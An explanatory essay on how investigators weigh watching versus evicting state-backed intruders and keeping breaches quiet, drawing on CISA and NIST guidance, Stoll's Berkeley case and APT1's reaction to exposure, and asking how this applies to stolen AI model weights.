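# Why investigators leave state hackers in place and keep victims quiet, and whether that holds for a stolen AI model

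## What has to be decided when a state intruder is found?

State-backed hackers break into computer networks on behalf of a government, as employees or contractors. Some copy secrets, and others prepare damage that their government may order later. When an intruder is found, investigators sometimes ask the victim to leave it in the network for a time and record what it does, which is called *watching*. The alternative is *eviction*, which means removing the intruder and every means of return it has set up. Investigators may also ask for *silence*, which means withholding news of the intrusion from the public and sometimes from the people it harms.

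Investigators have practical reasons for asking a victim to leave an intruder in place and keep quiet. They may want to learn which tools the intruder uses and who else it has hacked, or to find every way it could get back in before they close the first one. They may be preparing an arrest or a *takedown*, a coordinated operation to seize or disable the intruder's servers or malicious software. Meanwhile, the intruder can keep stealing, and people who do not know their data is gone do nothing to protect themselves.

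### How a state intrusion unfolds

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian federal agencies and private companies defend their networks. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for the federal agencies, include a table of what intruders do and which computer records give them away. In plainer words, and without the finer divisions, an intrusion runs like this:

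1. *Entry.* The intruder tricks an employee with a false email, exploits a flaw in a program that faces the internet, or logs in through a remote-access service that the staff use.
2. *Footholds.* It arranges ways to get back in. A foothold is one such means of access, for example a hidden program, a scheduled task that restarts that program, or a stolen password that still works.
3. *Spread.* It moves from the first machine to others and collects more passwords on the way. Its orders come from a *control server*, a computer through which the intruder directs the machines it has compromised.
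4. *Exfiltration.* It copies data out of the network, either over the channel that carries its orders or over a separate one.
5. *Long-term access.* It stays, quietly, with spare footholds in case it loses one.

A state intruder's whole purpose can be to prepare for a destructive attack. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, quotes a warning that Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, gave Congress in January 2024. She said that Chinese groups, including one known as Volt Typhoon, were "burrowing deep into our critical infrastructure" so that they could launch destructive attacks in a crisis. Such an intruder may have no interest in the victim's files, and the danger in leaving it in place is that its government could order the attack.

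Defenders seldom discover an intrusion at step one. They may first notice an odd login, which is part of step three, without knowing how the intruder entered, how many footholds it has or whether it has already taken data. CISA says that working out the type and extent of an intrusion is often the most challenging part of a response. It also warns that intruders often keep several hidden ways in, and can return to just-cleaned machines if the eviction was badly organised. Some intruders monitor the defenders and change their methods when they see a reaction, so CISA tells agencies to avoid a *tip-off*, which is any sign, in public or inside the network, from which an intruder could learn that it has been found.

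So there is an official case for holding back, at least briefly. But CISA also calls containment a high priority in its playbooks, and tells defenders to consider "the risk of allowing the adversary to persist" while they work out how far the intruder has got. It gives no time limit and no method for setting one, so the responder has to judge how long is too long.

### Three decisions that look like one

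The discovery of a state intruder raises three questions: when to evict the intruder, when to warn the people or firms that the intrusion harms, and when to tell the public. Each can have a different answer, so people who argue about whether investigators were right to "wait" are often arguing about different things.

A hypothetical company runs appointment software for forty hospitals. On a Monday, its security staff find a foreign intruder on a support server, and signs that it has copied the passwords the company's technicians use to log in to the hospitals' systems. They evict it that night. On Tuesday they phone all forty hospitals, which change the passwords. The company says nothing publicly for two months, because police abroad are preparing to seize the intruder's control server. It announces the breach on the day of the seizure.

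If the company's staff suspected footholds they had not found, they could instead have watched the intruder for two weeks and still called the hospitals on Tuesday, at some risk that one of the forty would let the news slip. Or they could have evicted the intruder on Monday night and called nobody. That would have been the worst of these choices for the hospitals, because the intruder would have lost one server but kept passwords that open forty other networks.

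The decisions constrain one another. A public announcement alerts the intruder, so it makes sense to evict the intruder by then. After eviction, the company can announce whenever it likes. But an intruder that loses all its footholds at once can guess why, so the need to avoid alerting it is then a weak reason to keep quiet about that network. Anyone who still wants to stay silent needs another reason, such as a planned seizure or a second victim in whose network investigators are still watching the same intruder.

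A private warning falls between these two, and how the defenders deliver it matters a good deal. CISA advises agencies to notify users of compromised machines by telephone rather than email, presumably because the intruder may be reading the email. *Partial notice* means telling selected parties who can act on a warning while keeping the news from the public. The investigators lose less secrecy this way than with a press release, but they still lose some, and they lose more as they tell more people.

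American policy does not clearly separate notifying other affected companies from notifying the public. The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) set the framework for the federal response to serious intrusions, and CISA's 2024 draft was still based on it. Under a single clause of the directive, federal responders "generally will defer to affected entities" on both kinds of notice, so the firm that discovered the break-in decides by default whether the other companies hear of it. If the government has to make a public statement because of a significant federal interest, it coordinates its approach with the victim as far as possible.

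The guidance covers eviction separately but is hardly more specific about it. The directive calls for responders to balance investigation and national security against public health and safety and a quick return to normal operations, but it assigns no weights to these. CISA's 2024 draft lists "when and how to implement response activities" as a separate decision for the lead agencies to make together. To inform that decision, it lists what participants can do, when they can do it, and how the incident is developing. It does not explicitly list harm to outsiders during a delay.

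### Who takes part, and what each wants

The directive splits the federal response into jobs that run at the same time. An official explanation that Government Technology appears to reproduce compares a cyber incident to arson, with some responders acting as "firefighters" who deal with the damage and others as "police" who look for the culprit.

The firefighters are the network defenders, meaning the victim's own security staff, any firm it hires, and CISA. They want to get the intruder out and keep it out. Those aims can conflict for a few days or weeks, because a fast eviction may miss a foothold. Jermaine Roebuck, who worked on threat hunting at CISA, told MeriTalk that organisations had struggled for years with which steps to take, and in what order, to evict advanced intruders. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced software that helps defenders draw up an eviction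 plan. Defenders therefore have a reason to wait only until they have mapped the footholds well enough to act.

Criminal investigators, led in the United States by the FBI, want evidence that will stand up in court and a person to charge. Wiping and rebuilding a machine removes the intruder but also destroys much of the evidence, which helps explain why CISA tells agencies to collect evidence and coordinate with law enforcement first. Filing charges also ends the secrecy around the intrusion, unless a court keeps the case sealed.

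The arson comparison fails for counterintelligence officers. Nobody expects the police to ask a fire crew to let a house burn so that they can see where the arsonist goes next, but a counterintelligence officer may have good reason to make roughly that request. Counterintelligence means identifying a foreign intelligence service's operations and then frustrating, deceiving or exploiting them. Success might mean knowing which companies the service will try next month, or feeding it false documents. It need not involve a trial, and it may depend on the service never learning that anybody saw it. Repair ends when the network is clean, but a counterintelligence operation has no natural end because there is nearly always more to learn, so a limit on the silence has to come from outside the operation.

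A victim may not be able to tell which of these aims is behind a request to keep quiet. The Obama administration put the FBI in charge of investigating significant incidents because a foreign state might be behind them, and it gave the investigators both law enforcement and national security work, including "gathering intelligence". The same agents can want both to arrest the intruder and to watch for longer. According to CISA's *DHS Role in Cyber Incident Response*, the federal centre responsible for intelligence support served the government's effort and did not work with the affected company. Such analysts can use what is learned from watching an intruder without dealing with the people harmed by the delay.

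The victim company wants its business running again, and it also has to think about lawsuits, customers, employees, journalists and legal duties to disclose. When the victim is a private firm, the federal government usually leaves these matters to the firm. An FBI request to say nothing may be a burden to a company that wants to warn its customers, but some companies would rather not warn them and may welcome the request.

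Regulators want early reports from every firm they oversee. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but ExecutiveGov reported that the final regulations had not taken effect and that the administration had delayed the rule until May 2026. Federal civilian agencies must notify CISA within one hour of determining that an incident has occurred. A victim can meet either deadline without telling the public or the people whose records the intruder copied.

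Those people want a warning while they can still act on it, for example by changing a password, freezing their credit or, if they are named in a sensitive file, cancelling a trip abroad. They have the most to lose from delay but usually have no say in it. Employees of the US Postal Service and people with records at the federal personnel office were in this position in the mid-2010s, after intruders took their records. Investigators may well know of such victims first, since the directive makes identifying further victims part of the FBI's job. Yet by default the original victim decides whether to tell other affected companies, and it may have its own reasons to delay.

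### When the target is an AI model

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called *weights*, billions of values that training adjusts until the model works. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their *frontier models*, the most capable in existence at a given time, under their own control and sell access over the internet, which lets them refuse requests and ban users. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without those controls. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls safeguards "effectively meaningless" once a developer has published a model's weights, and a stolen copy puts its holder in much the same position. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains that the weights embody the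 computing power, data and methods that went into training, so a thief need not pay for them again. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, figures that have long since been exceeded. To use the file, the thief needs only computers to run it and knowledge of the model's structure, which the weights themselves may reveal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), adds that weights can disclose some of the techniques used to create them, which would also help a state build its next model. There is already clear interest in copying frontier models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that, according to three US agencies, China-based companies were using distillation against American ones. Distillation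 trains one model on another's outputs and does not involve taking the weights. No state theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, so anyone deciding how to handle one has to reason from other kinds of breach.

The three decisions would be the same in such a theft as in the hospital example, but the thief could be using the model while investigators were still watching the network. Whatever the intruder takes, the value of keeping quiet depends on what somebody does with the extra time, and other people bear the harm of the delay. When does the value of secrecy exceed that harm?

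## What do investigators learn by watching an intruder?

Investigators can search a compromised machine for what an intruder left behind. If they also watch the intruder, they can see which server it goes to next, whose password it uses, and where it sends the files it copies. The argument for leaving an intruder in place depends on this extra information.

### How a watch works

Suppose the appointment-software company in the earlier example decides to watch its intruder for two weeks. Its security staff start by recording the traffic that enters and leaves the servers the intruder uses and, where they can, every command the intruder types. They prefer to attach the recorder to the network cable, because an intruder with administrator privileges can see a new program running on the server.

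Investigators use the recordings to list the intruder's footholds. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) include questions for this work, covering the stages of an intrusion from entry to exfiltration. Responders also have to find out which accounts the intruder has taken over and what privileges those accounts have.

Each time a hidden program contacts its control server, the recording captures that server's address. Investigators can take the address to the firm that rents out the server and share it with other organisations, which can search their own records for machines that have contacted it. A match probably means there is another victim, which may not have noticed the intrusion. In the example, the company might learn this way that the same intruder was inside a firm that makes hospital scanners.

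Addresses go out of date, though, because intruders often change servers between operations. CISA notes that advanced intruders may also use different servers against different targets, or switch servers when someone detects them. An intruder's methods, such as using ordinary administrator's tools to hide, stay useful to defenders for longer, so CISA tells agencies to search by method where they can, although this is harder. An hour of recording may be enough to capture an address, but learning how an intruder works usually takes longer, which is a reason to keep watching.

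The recordings may also help identify the intruders by showing their working hours, the commands they favour and the language of their passwords. For prosecutors to use this evidence, someone must document it properly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* calls for a log of who handled each piece of evidence, the date and time, and where it was stored.

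Then the company evicts the intruder everywhere at once. In a single night, its staff disable the stolen accounts, remove the hidden programs and block the control servers. The eviction software that CISA released in 2025 includes a database of countermeasures. Defenders choose from it based on the methods they have seen the intruder use, so they can make a more specific plan if they have recorded more of the intruder's activity.

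While they watch, the staff have to keep their own conversations off the network, since an intruder that controls the mail server can read the plan to remove it. Talking over the compromised network is a common mistake among responders, according to *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its counterparts in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST suggests preparing other channels in advance, including meetings in person and notes on paper. CISA advises agencies to run their security team's systems separately from the office network. It also warns against submitting the intruder's programs to a public analysis service, where the intruder could look for them.

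### Why defenders try to evict only once

An intruder who loses nine of ten footholds still has access and can use the tenth to replace them, so removing most of the footholds may achieve very little for the victim.

Even a good search can easily miss a foothold when the intruder has many. If defenders find each of *n* footholds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − *p*ⁿ. With ten footholds and a 90% chance of finding each, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, so the intruder keeps access about 65% of the time. To reduce that risk to roughly 10%, the defenders would need a 99% chance of finding each foothold.

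Watching can raise *p*, because an intruder exposes a foothold by using it. Suppose that an initial search has a 70% chance of finding each of the ten. Suppose also that on any given day there is a 10% chance that the intruder uses a particular foothold the defenders have missed, and that the recordings then reveal it. After *t* days, the chance that the defenders know of a given foothold is 1 − 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ. If they then evict everything they know about, the results are:

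| Days of watching | Chance of knowing a given foothold | Chance that at least one of ten survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 97% |
| 14 | 93% | 51% |
| 28 | 98% | 15% |
| 42 | 99.6% | 4% |
| 56 | 99.9% | 1% |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values. The first four weeks cut the risk by 82 percentage points and the next four by only 14, because there is less left to find. On these figures, a victim could reasonably wait some weeks to evict the intruder completely, but would need a different reason to wait most of a year.

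Two of the assumptions are questionable. Footholds are often not independent. If the intruder has put the same hidden program on ten machines, defenders who recognise one copy can search for the rest. In the extreme case, they find either all ten or none. With a 90% chance of finding each copy, their risk of missing any is then 10% instead of 65%, so they have less need to watch the intruder.

The second assumption is that the intruder will eventually use every foothold. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes an intruder who created an account on a little-used computer and left it untouched for six months. He also hid programs in another machine's system software and used them almost a year later to gain a system manager's powers, even though someone had repaired the flaw he first exploited. If one of the ten footholds in the calculation lies idle like this, the chance that at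 least one survives never falls below 30%, however long the defenders watch, because only a better search would find the idle one.

Evicting an intruder too early can fail even against footholds that defenders know about. The joint advisory warns against resetting passwords too soon, because the intruder probably has other passwords and may have access to the directory that controls every account on the network. After a reset, it can use another password, create new ones or forge the digital tickets that prove a user has logged in. To stop such forgery on a Windows network, administrators have to change the password of the account that signs the tickets twice, because the system keeps the last two passwords. The first change has to spread through the network before they make the second. The advisory also discourages blocking a control server at once, because the intruder can replace it cheaply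 and the defenders lose sight of the intruder's activity.

Thoroughness does not always require secrecy, however. In 2021 the US government was responding to a campaign that it attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service and that had affected users of SolarWinds Orion, a network-management program. *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats* (Goldstein, 2021) urged every organisation that might have been affected to work through new eviction steps, even though some would find this slow or need outside help. The stated purpose was to reduce the chance that the intruder kept a foothold. CISA published this openly, months into the response, because defenders still had good reason to find every foothold even though the Russians had every reason to know they were looking.

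### Stoll's pursuit at Berkeley

Clifford Stoll was an astronomer at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California that did no classified work. In August 1986 the laboratory's accounts did not balance in its accounting program, because somebody had added a user account without a billing address. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, reported that someone from the laboratory had tried to break into one of the center's computers. The staff deleted the account, but then saw someone with a system manager's powers trying to alter the accounting records.

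The staff connected printers and recorders to every incoming line. Within a few days the intruder returned, and the printouts showed him using a flaw in a text editor to take control of the system. The staff suspected a student prankster from the nearby university and decided to catch him in the act. Stoll says they approached it as a short scientific exercise to find out who was breaking in and record the weaknesses he exploited, but it took nearly a year.

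The laboratory's reasons for leaving the intruder in place changed as its staff learned more. They saw him using their computers to reach others, mostly at military sites and defence contractors, and searching files for words such as "nuclear" and "norad". Over ten months they watched him attack about 450 computers and enter more than 30. Stoll argued that locking him out would at best have protected only the laboratory. Changing every password on hundreds of machines was impractical, so the staff could not have been sure he was gone. Locking him out would barely have reduced his access to MILNET, the military's unclassified network, and the laboratory would no longer have seen what he did there.

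The trace led to a defence contractor in Virginia, whose modems the intruder had been using to place hundreds of short calls around the United States. The telephone bills showed that he had started many months before the laboratory noticed him. When the laboratory's staff alerted the contractor, it tightened access to the modems and the calls stopped, but the intruder reached the laboratory by other links.

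#### Recording him without his noticing

The intruder checked whether anyone was watching him. He looked at who was logged in and disconnected quickly if he found a system manager. He also searched the staff's email for the names of his stolen accounts and for any mention of himself. The laboratory therefore kept its recorders outside the computers, on the lines leading into them, where even a user with full system privileges could not detect them. Other equipment monitored those lines for the names of stolen accounts and set off an operator's pager when one appeared.

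The staff discussed security by telephone and held meetings to stop rumours. They also sent false electronic messages for the intruder to find, which made him feel safer. Stoll admits that a few leaks occurred anyway and the laboratory was lucky to recover from them.

The intruder's habits gave the staff clues to his location, though they misread some. He was busiest around noon in California, which is evening in Germany. He sometimes used German passwords, and his commands came from a different version of Unix than the one used at Berkeley. Network delays suggested that he was overseas. Each clue baffled Stoll at the time, because the staff still expected a local student. Only a complete trace of the connection could establish where he was.

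#### The decoy files

With a court order and help from telephone companies and network operators, the investigators traced him to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe and then to a public modem in another German city. The trace stalled there because he rarely stayed connected for more than a few minutes, and the technicians needed longer to find the telephone he was using.

The staff wrote fake memos for the intruder to find, describing in government jargon how computers would support the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme of the time. They put these *decoys* on an obscure laboratory computer, restricted access to their owner and a system manager, and set alarms. One day the intruder found the files and read them for more than an hour, and the technicians completed the trace.

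The files also included form letters offering more documents by post from a fictitious secretary. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to her, asking to join the mailing list and requesting "classified information". Stoll concluded that somebody in Germany had passed the text to a contact in America, and that he was seeing attempted espionage, which he left to the FBI.

Unlike passive recording, the decoys kept the intruder connected long enough to locate his telephone and exposed a second person who had never touched the laboratory's computers. Planting a decoy earlier might have produced the hour-long connection sooner and shortened the watch, but the technicians would still have had to trace him across the intervening networks and into Germany first.

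#### What the watch cost

The laboratory limited what the intruder could do. An operator watched him on a monitor and could disconnect him or disable a command if he began to delete files. When he seemed to be entering a sensitive computer or copying sensitive files, the staff could add noise to the line so that he would blame a bad connection.

The laboratory's staff also warned the managers of the computers he attacked, though sometimes the FBI or the military did it. A few managers agreed to leave their systems open, but more often they shut him out at once. This partial notice did not spoil the surveillance, because it looked to the intruder as though almost everyone except the laboratory had noticed him. Without the warnings, most of his targets probably would not have known about the attacks. Despite hundreds of attempted logins, only five sites contacted the laboratory because they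 had detected an attempt themselves.

The intruder still did some harm. He read private mail and downloaded password files, which he decoded on his own computer and used within a week. He killed several running tasks and unknowingly caused a physics experiment to lose data. He obtained unclassified abstracts of US Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe from a military database. Before the laboratory detected him, he had entered a computer that controlled a medical experiment in real time, and Stoll thought a patient might have been severely injured. The operator's monitor offered little protection against such an accident, which could happen before anyone understood which machine he was in. He also entered some sites by routes the laboratory could not monitor.

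Stoll asked whether staying open had made the laboratory a party to attacks on others, and perhaps legally responsible for the damage, but he did not settle the question. His strongest defence is that the intruder had other ways to reach those computers and that watching the intruder led to warnings. That defence would be much weaker for a victim that watched and told nobody.

#### Arrests and an incomplete eviction

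When the watch ended, the laboratory did not carry out the complete eviction that the theory recommends. After the successful traces, the FBI assured the laboratory that the intruder would not try again, and the staff began to clean up the systems. The only sure remedy was to rebuild every system from its original code, change all passwords overnight and recheck each user, but the laboratory judged this impractical with more than a thousand users. Instead, it made old passwords expire, abolished shared accounts, compared some system programs with clean copies and hired a student to look for remaining security holes. The student found several. In effect, the laboratory relied on the police to remove the intruder. That may be enough against one person, but an intelligence service can assign someone else to continue the intrusion.

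American police had shown little interest until somebody could put a figure on the loss. The FBI then took the case more seriously after new criminal laws gave it firmer grounds for prosecution. Prosecutors in Bremen and California worked on the case, as did the US Department of Justice. Stoll's paper appeared in May 1988, before any trial. He reported that the authorities had apprehended some people, but he did not know how far the prosecutions had gone. His account is good evidence that investigators can trace an intruder across borders by watching, but it cannot show how well the recordings served as evidence in court.

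### What official guidance says about delay

The clearest case for holding back is in the five-country advisory published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Like CISA in its playbooks, the agencies tell responders to collect evidence before they act and to avoid tipping off the intruder. Even looking up or visiting the intruder's server can give the defenders away. The agencies are equally critical of blocking one address after another without finding out how the intruder's program got in, which they call playing "whack-a-mole".

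The same agencies tell defenders to repair known flaws in internet-facing machines immediately, starting with the one the intruder used, if they know it. The intruder may well notice the repairs. When defenders must avoid alerting the intruder, for example to gather intelligence, the agencies suggest leaving the compromised accounts working but limiting what they can do. The appointment-software company could let the intruder keep its stolen technician's account but quietly remove that account's access to the forty hospitals. The intruder might notice this too, but the hospitals would be much safer until it did.

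NIST's older guide is stricter. It acknowledges that some organisations move an attacker into a *sandbox*, an isolated system where defenders can study the attacker, but it tells them not to monitor an attacker in any other way. This is partly because an organisation that knowingly leaves a compromised machine running may be liable if the attacker uses it against somebody else. NIST also calls delayed containment dangerous because the attacker could gain greater access or break into more systems. It warns that trying to identify the attacking computer can be slow and futile, and can distract staff from getting the business running again.

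By that standard the Berkeley laboratory was in the wrong. It left the intruder on real machines knowing that he was using them to attack others, which, according to the older guide, exposes a site to liability. A sandbox that blocked his outgoing connections would have protected the other sites, but he would soon have noticed the block. Allowing those connections would have left the legal problem unsolved.

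The current edition, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), is less restrictive. It tells responders to balance recovering quickly against observing the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. The passage on sandboxes no longer forbids other forms of monitoring or mentions liability for attacks on third parties. NIST still advises the response team to consult its lawyers before trying a sandbox, and repeats the warning that deliberate delay can be dangerous. Rewording a technical manual does not remove any legal liability, so a victim would be unwise to treat the change as permission.

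NIST also warns against acting too hastily. Responders who search only superficially for further footholds may underestimate the intrusion and let it continue indefinitely on machines that nobody is monitoring. Haste can also cause immediate damage. The older guide describes how a malicious program may regularly contact another machine and overwrite the disk if that contact fails because a defender has unplugged the network cable.

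CISA says that federal agencies with advanced defences and enough skilled staff might redirect an intruder to a sandbox or to a *honeynet*, a false network built for study. They can also plant invented data, the kind of bait that worked at Berkeley, and fake accounts, both of which raise an alarm when someone touches them. Fake accounts are easier, because defenders can set them up before any intrusion and benefit without letting a known intruder roam. State intruders have often spent months on the real network by the time anyone finds them, so they know what ought to be there and are harder to redirect.

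## What does an intruder do once it knows it has been found?

Keeping quiet helps defenders only if an intruder would do something worse once it knew it had been found. CISA's advice to avoid tipping off intruders and investigators' requests to say nothing both depend on this assumption. Security firms and researchers have recorded how some state-backed groups behaved after exposure, so the assumption can be roughly checked.

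### Four possible reactions

Suppose the appointment-software company is three days into its two-week watch when the intruder realises the staff have seen it. It could erase its tools and the records of its activity, then leave. The company would lose evidence, and perhaps the chance to trace other victims through the control server. But the theft would stop, at least for a while, and the forty hospitals might well prefer that to eleven more days of watching.

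The intruder could instead hide deeper, by abandoning the footholds it thinks the staff know about and leaving the others idle. The recordings reveal a foothold only when the intruder uses it, so continuing to watch won't reveal the idle ones. In the earlier calculation with ten footholds, the company has a 92% chance of missing at least one if the intruder goes quiet after three days, compared with 51% if it suspects nothing for the full two weeks. The staff might also mistake the lack of activity for a sign that they have succeeded.

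If the intruder changes its tools and servers and carries on, the company can no longer see much of what the intruder does, and the addresses its staff have recorded and shared are immediately out of date.

Or the intruder could take as much as possible before its access closes. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has been copying 2 gigabytes a night to avoid attention. Over a fourteen-night watch it would take 28 gigabytes. If a tip-off made it copy 50 gigabytes an hour instead, it would pass that total in 34 minutes. The danger of a sudden rush therefore depends on how long the intruder keeps its access after the tip-off. In this example, a company that can close every route within half an hour loses less data by evicting the intruder on the first night than by watching it for two weeks, but a company that has not found every route can't count on that.

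Some intruders may also do damage on their way out. Tom Kellermann, a security officer at Trend Micro, claimed in the firm's *Targeted Attack Trends* that a growing number of attackers used destructive attacks, some of them to hinder the people responding. Such an attack would be the most serious reaction from a group like Volt Typhoon, which the US government believes is already in position to do damage.

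### What former officials expect

In the autumn of 2014, the White House, the State Department and the US Postal Service each put off fully shutting out an intruder. In *Why the US Doesn't Immediately Halt Hackers During an Attack*, Sternstein asked former officials why. Jasper Graham, who had spent 15 years at the National Security Agency, said that if an agency announced a breach on the first day, the intruder would stop all operations and remove or destroy its tools, along with the evidence they held. He thought other agencies needed that evidence too, because a late stage of the attack might be the only part they could detect on their own networks.

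An unnamed senior administration official quoted by Sternstein expected a different reaction. The official said that if law enforcement advised that going public could make the intruder "hide deeper in the system", the government often waited until it could prevent that. The Postal Service defended its own delay on similar grounds.

Most victims would be glad to see an intruder stop all operations, as Graham predicts, so the investigators would bear most of the loss. But if the intruder stays and becomes harder to find, as the official predicts, the victim has its own reason to keep quiet.

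Tim Ryan, a former FBI agent who had supervised cybercrime cases, was more concerned with when to stop watching an intruder. He compared the decision to one about a wiretap on a drug cartel, which keeps selling drugs while the police listen. He said an agency had to ask whether it could reduce the risk to people and property without the intruder finding out.

This is expert testimony rather than measurement. Graham had no inside knowledge of the three breaches, Ryan was not discussing any particular case, and neither said how often intruders had reacted in the way he described. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence command, made a similar forecast after WikiLeaks released American diplomatic cables in 2010. *FOIA Release Reveals Fusion Cell Assessment of 2010 WikiLeaks Impact* (National Security Archive, 2020) reports that the command's analysts judged that the cables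 gave away what the United States knew about other states' hacking. The cables disclosed particular malicious programs and server addresses, SecureWorld reported, and the analysts expected the hackers to change their servers. SecureWorld also notes that defenders sometimes reveal such knowledge on purpose, to force an intruder to discard its tools. Defenders can prepare an eviction before a deliberate disclosure, which a leak does not allow.

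### Signs inside the network

An intruder can learn from a victim's repairs that it has been found, even if nothing appears in the news. Aldridge (2012), in *Remediating Targeted-threat Intrusions*, describes what the American security firm Mandiant saw when victims fixed each problem as they found it, the "whack-a-mole" approach that the five-country advisory warns against. The intruder could work out from each repair which of its programs and servers the victim had found, and it stopped using them. The victim typically did not know that the theft was continuing until an outsider, such as the police, reported another intrusion.

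*Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (Essner, 2014), a Mandiant slide presentation, lists similar behaviour from the firm's investigations. Some intruders changed their working hours to match the victim's, so that they could counter the defenders while the defenders were working. When defenders blocked the servers through which staff reached the web, intruders switched to the victim's own remote-access service. At least one intruder replaced all its tools and servers within two days. Mandiant sells help against such intruders and doesn't say how often each reaction occurred, but its investigators saw these reactions first-hand.

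Keeping the breach out of the press doesn't prevent any of this. If the appointment-software company resets one stolen password, the intruder may know within a day, even if nothing has been announced. Aldridge therefore tells victims to hold off until they can evict the intruder all at once, and estimates that preparation takes four to eight weeks.

Aldridge intends this advice for inexperienced victims that can see little of their own networks and whose intruders have probably been active for years. An organisation that detects intruders within hours and can see which machines they have reached may do better to throw them out at once. Even an inexperienced victim should act immediately if criminals are stealing cash in near real time, because the continuing theft does more harm than alerting them would. The same may apply when an intruder is almost certainly about to steal something whose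 loss would be severe.

Technical signs also don't always have the effect that the advice predicts. Stoll's intruder kept using the Berkeley laboratory even as other sites shut him out. An intruder with hundreds of targets expects to lose some, so losing one may not make it suspect that anyone is watching at another.

### APT1 after its exposure

The best-documented reaction to publicity is that of APT1, a Chinese hacking group. Security firms use "APT", short for "advanced persistent threat", to label groups they believe work for states or are similarly persistent. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant identified APT1 as a unit of the Chinese army and published a detailed account of its spying on 141 victims. It also released more than 3,000 *indicators*, technical traces such as server addresses that defenders can search for (Mcwhorter, 2013, *Mandiant Exposes APT1*). China denied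 the accusation.

The group reacted within a day. According to Essner, it stopped using some of its internet addresses, changed their registration records, removed hidden programs and cleared the folders where it had gathered files to steal. It also installed new hidden programs, so it was securing its access while erasing evidence. Mandiant's security chief told US senators that the group "just went bye-bye for now", according to Softpedia's *Chinese Hackers Start Cleaning Their Tracks After Mandiant Report*.

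APT1 resumed its intrusions after 33 days and took 153 days to return to its normal level, as calculated from Mandiant's dates in *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a study by graduate students at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs. SiliconANGLE's *China’s APT groups can’t stop hacking US* (2014) puts the return to normal at 160 days. By May 2013, the group had abandoned most of the servers and addresses that Mandiant had published and was moving to new tools, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s APT1 Changing Tactics, Rebuilding*.

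Mandiant's figures may overstate the pause. The firm compared 2013 with the three previous years, which helps to rule out the usual lull at Chinese New Year. But it measured activity by counting connections to control servers, so a group that moved to servers unknown to Mandiant would have looked inactive while it carried on. In late April, when Mandiant was still counting less activity than normal, SecurityWeek reported that researchers at another firm, Cyber Squared, had seen little change in the group's tactics.

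Mandiant's evidence also conflicts on whether exposing one group alarmed the others. In a follow-up in May 2013, Mandiant found no significant change among the more than 20 other groups it tracked in China. A year later, Essner wrote that all the Chinese groups had acted together after the report. If Essner is right, publicity about one intruder can disrupt the monitoring of another, but the published material does not resolve the contradiction.

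Essner reports that APT1 changed only what Mandiant had disclosed, while the indicators the firm had withheld stayed the same. Earlier, in January, the *New York Times* had revealed that Chinese hackers were in its own network, but that coverage had not stopped the intrusions. On this evidence, an intruder learns more from a list of its servers than from a news story about the break-in. A victim could therefore announce a breach, withhold the technical details and keep some of its ability to watch the intruder. That would be risky inside the network named in the announcement, because the intruder would know where to look for monitoring tools.

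### Eight groups after publicity

The Columbia SIPA students examined whether other groups behaved like APT1, in a project for the bank Standard Chartered. They counted nine groups but named and profiled only eight, choosing groups that were prominent and that security firms had often written about. For each group, they compared its known activity with the dates of criminal charges and reports exposing it, then interviewed specialists in government, industry and universities to check their conclusions.

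| Group and suspected sponsor | What followed exposure |
|---|---|
| APT1, China | Stopped for 33 days after the 2013 report. No recognisable activity after US charges in 2014 |
| APT10, China | Retooled for months after a 2013 report. Disrupted for about seven weeks by a 2017 report. No known activity after US charges in 2018 |
| APT28, Russia | Paused for about three months after US charges in 2018. Sometimes more active after reports |
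| APT29, Russia | No clear effect |
| APT33, Iran | No clear effect |
| APT34, Iran | Stopped for eight to ten weeks after a leak that identified its members |
| APT38, North Korea | Continued despite reports and US charges |
| Cobalt, criminal | No clear effect, since reports came after its operations had ended |

Publicity often slowed these groups for weeks but rarely stopped them. Even the two Chinese groups that seemed to disappear may not have stopped. The students thought APT1's staff had probably moved to other government units, and China was reorganising its military hackers at about the same time. From around 2014, public reports generally had less effect, which the study attributes to groups building new tools continually instead of waiting for the old ones to be exposed.

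These findings mainly concern whether exposure deters a group, but an investigator who wants silence worries about whether defenders can still see the group afterwards. The evidence from APT29 is mixed. It used a program called SeaDuke in its 2015–16 intrusion at the Democratic National Committee, although the security firm Symantec had publicly described the program in August 2015. But many analysts believed APT29 had gone quiet after early 2017, until another firm, ESET, reported in October 2019 that the group had been working all along with new tools. A pause in a table like this one can therefore mean that a group stopped or that it hid well.

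Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* describes a review by the defence company BAE Systems, which found that exposed groups' most common response was to change their tactics. After the 2017 report, APT10 gave up some tools and used different tools and servers for different targets. This made the group's operations harder for BAE Systems to map, which is the loss investigators say they fear.

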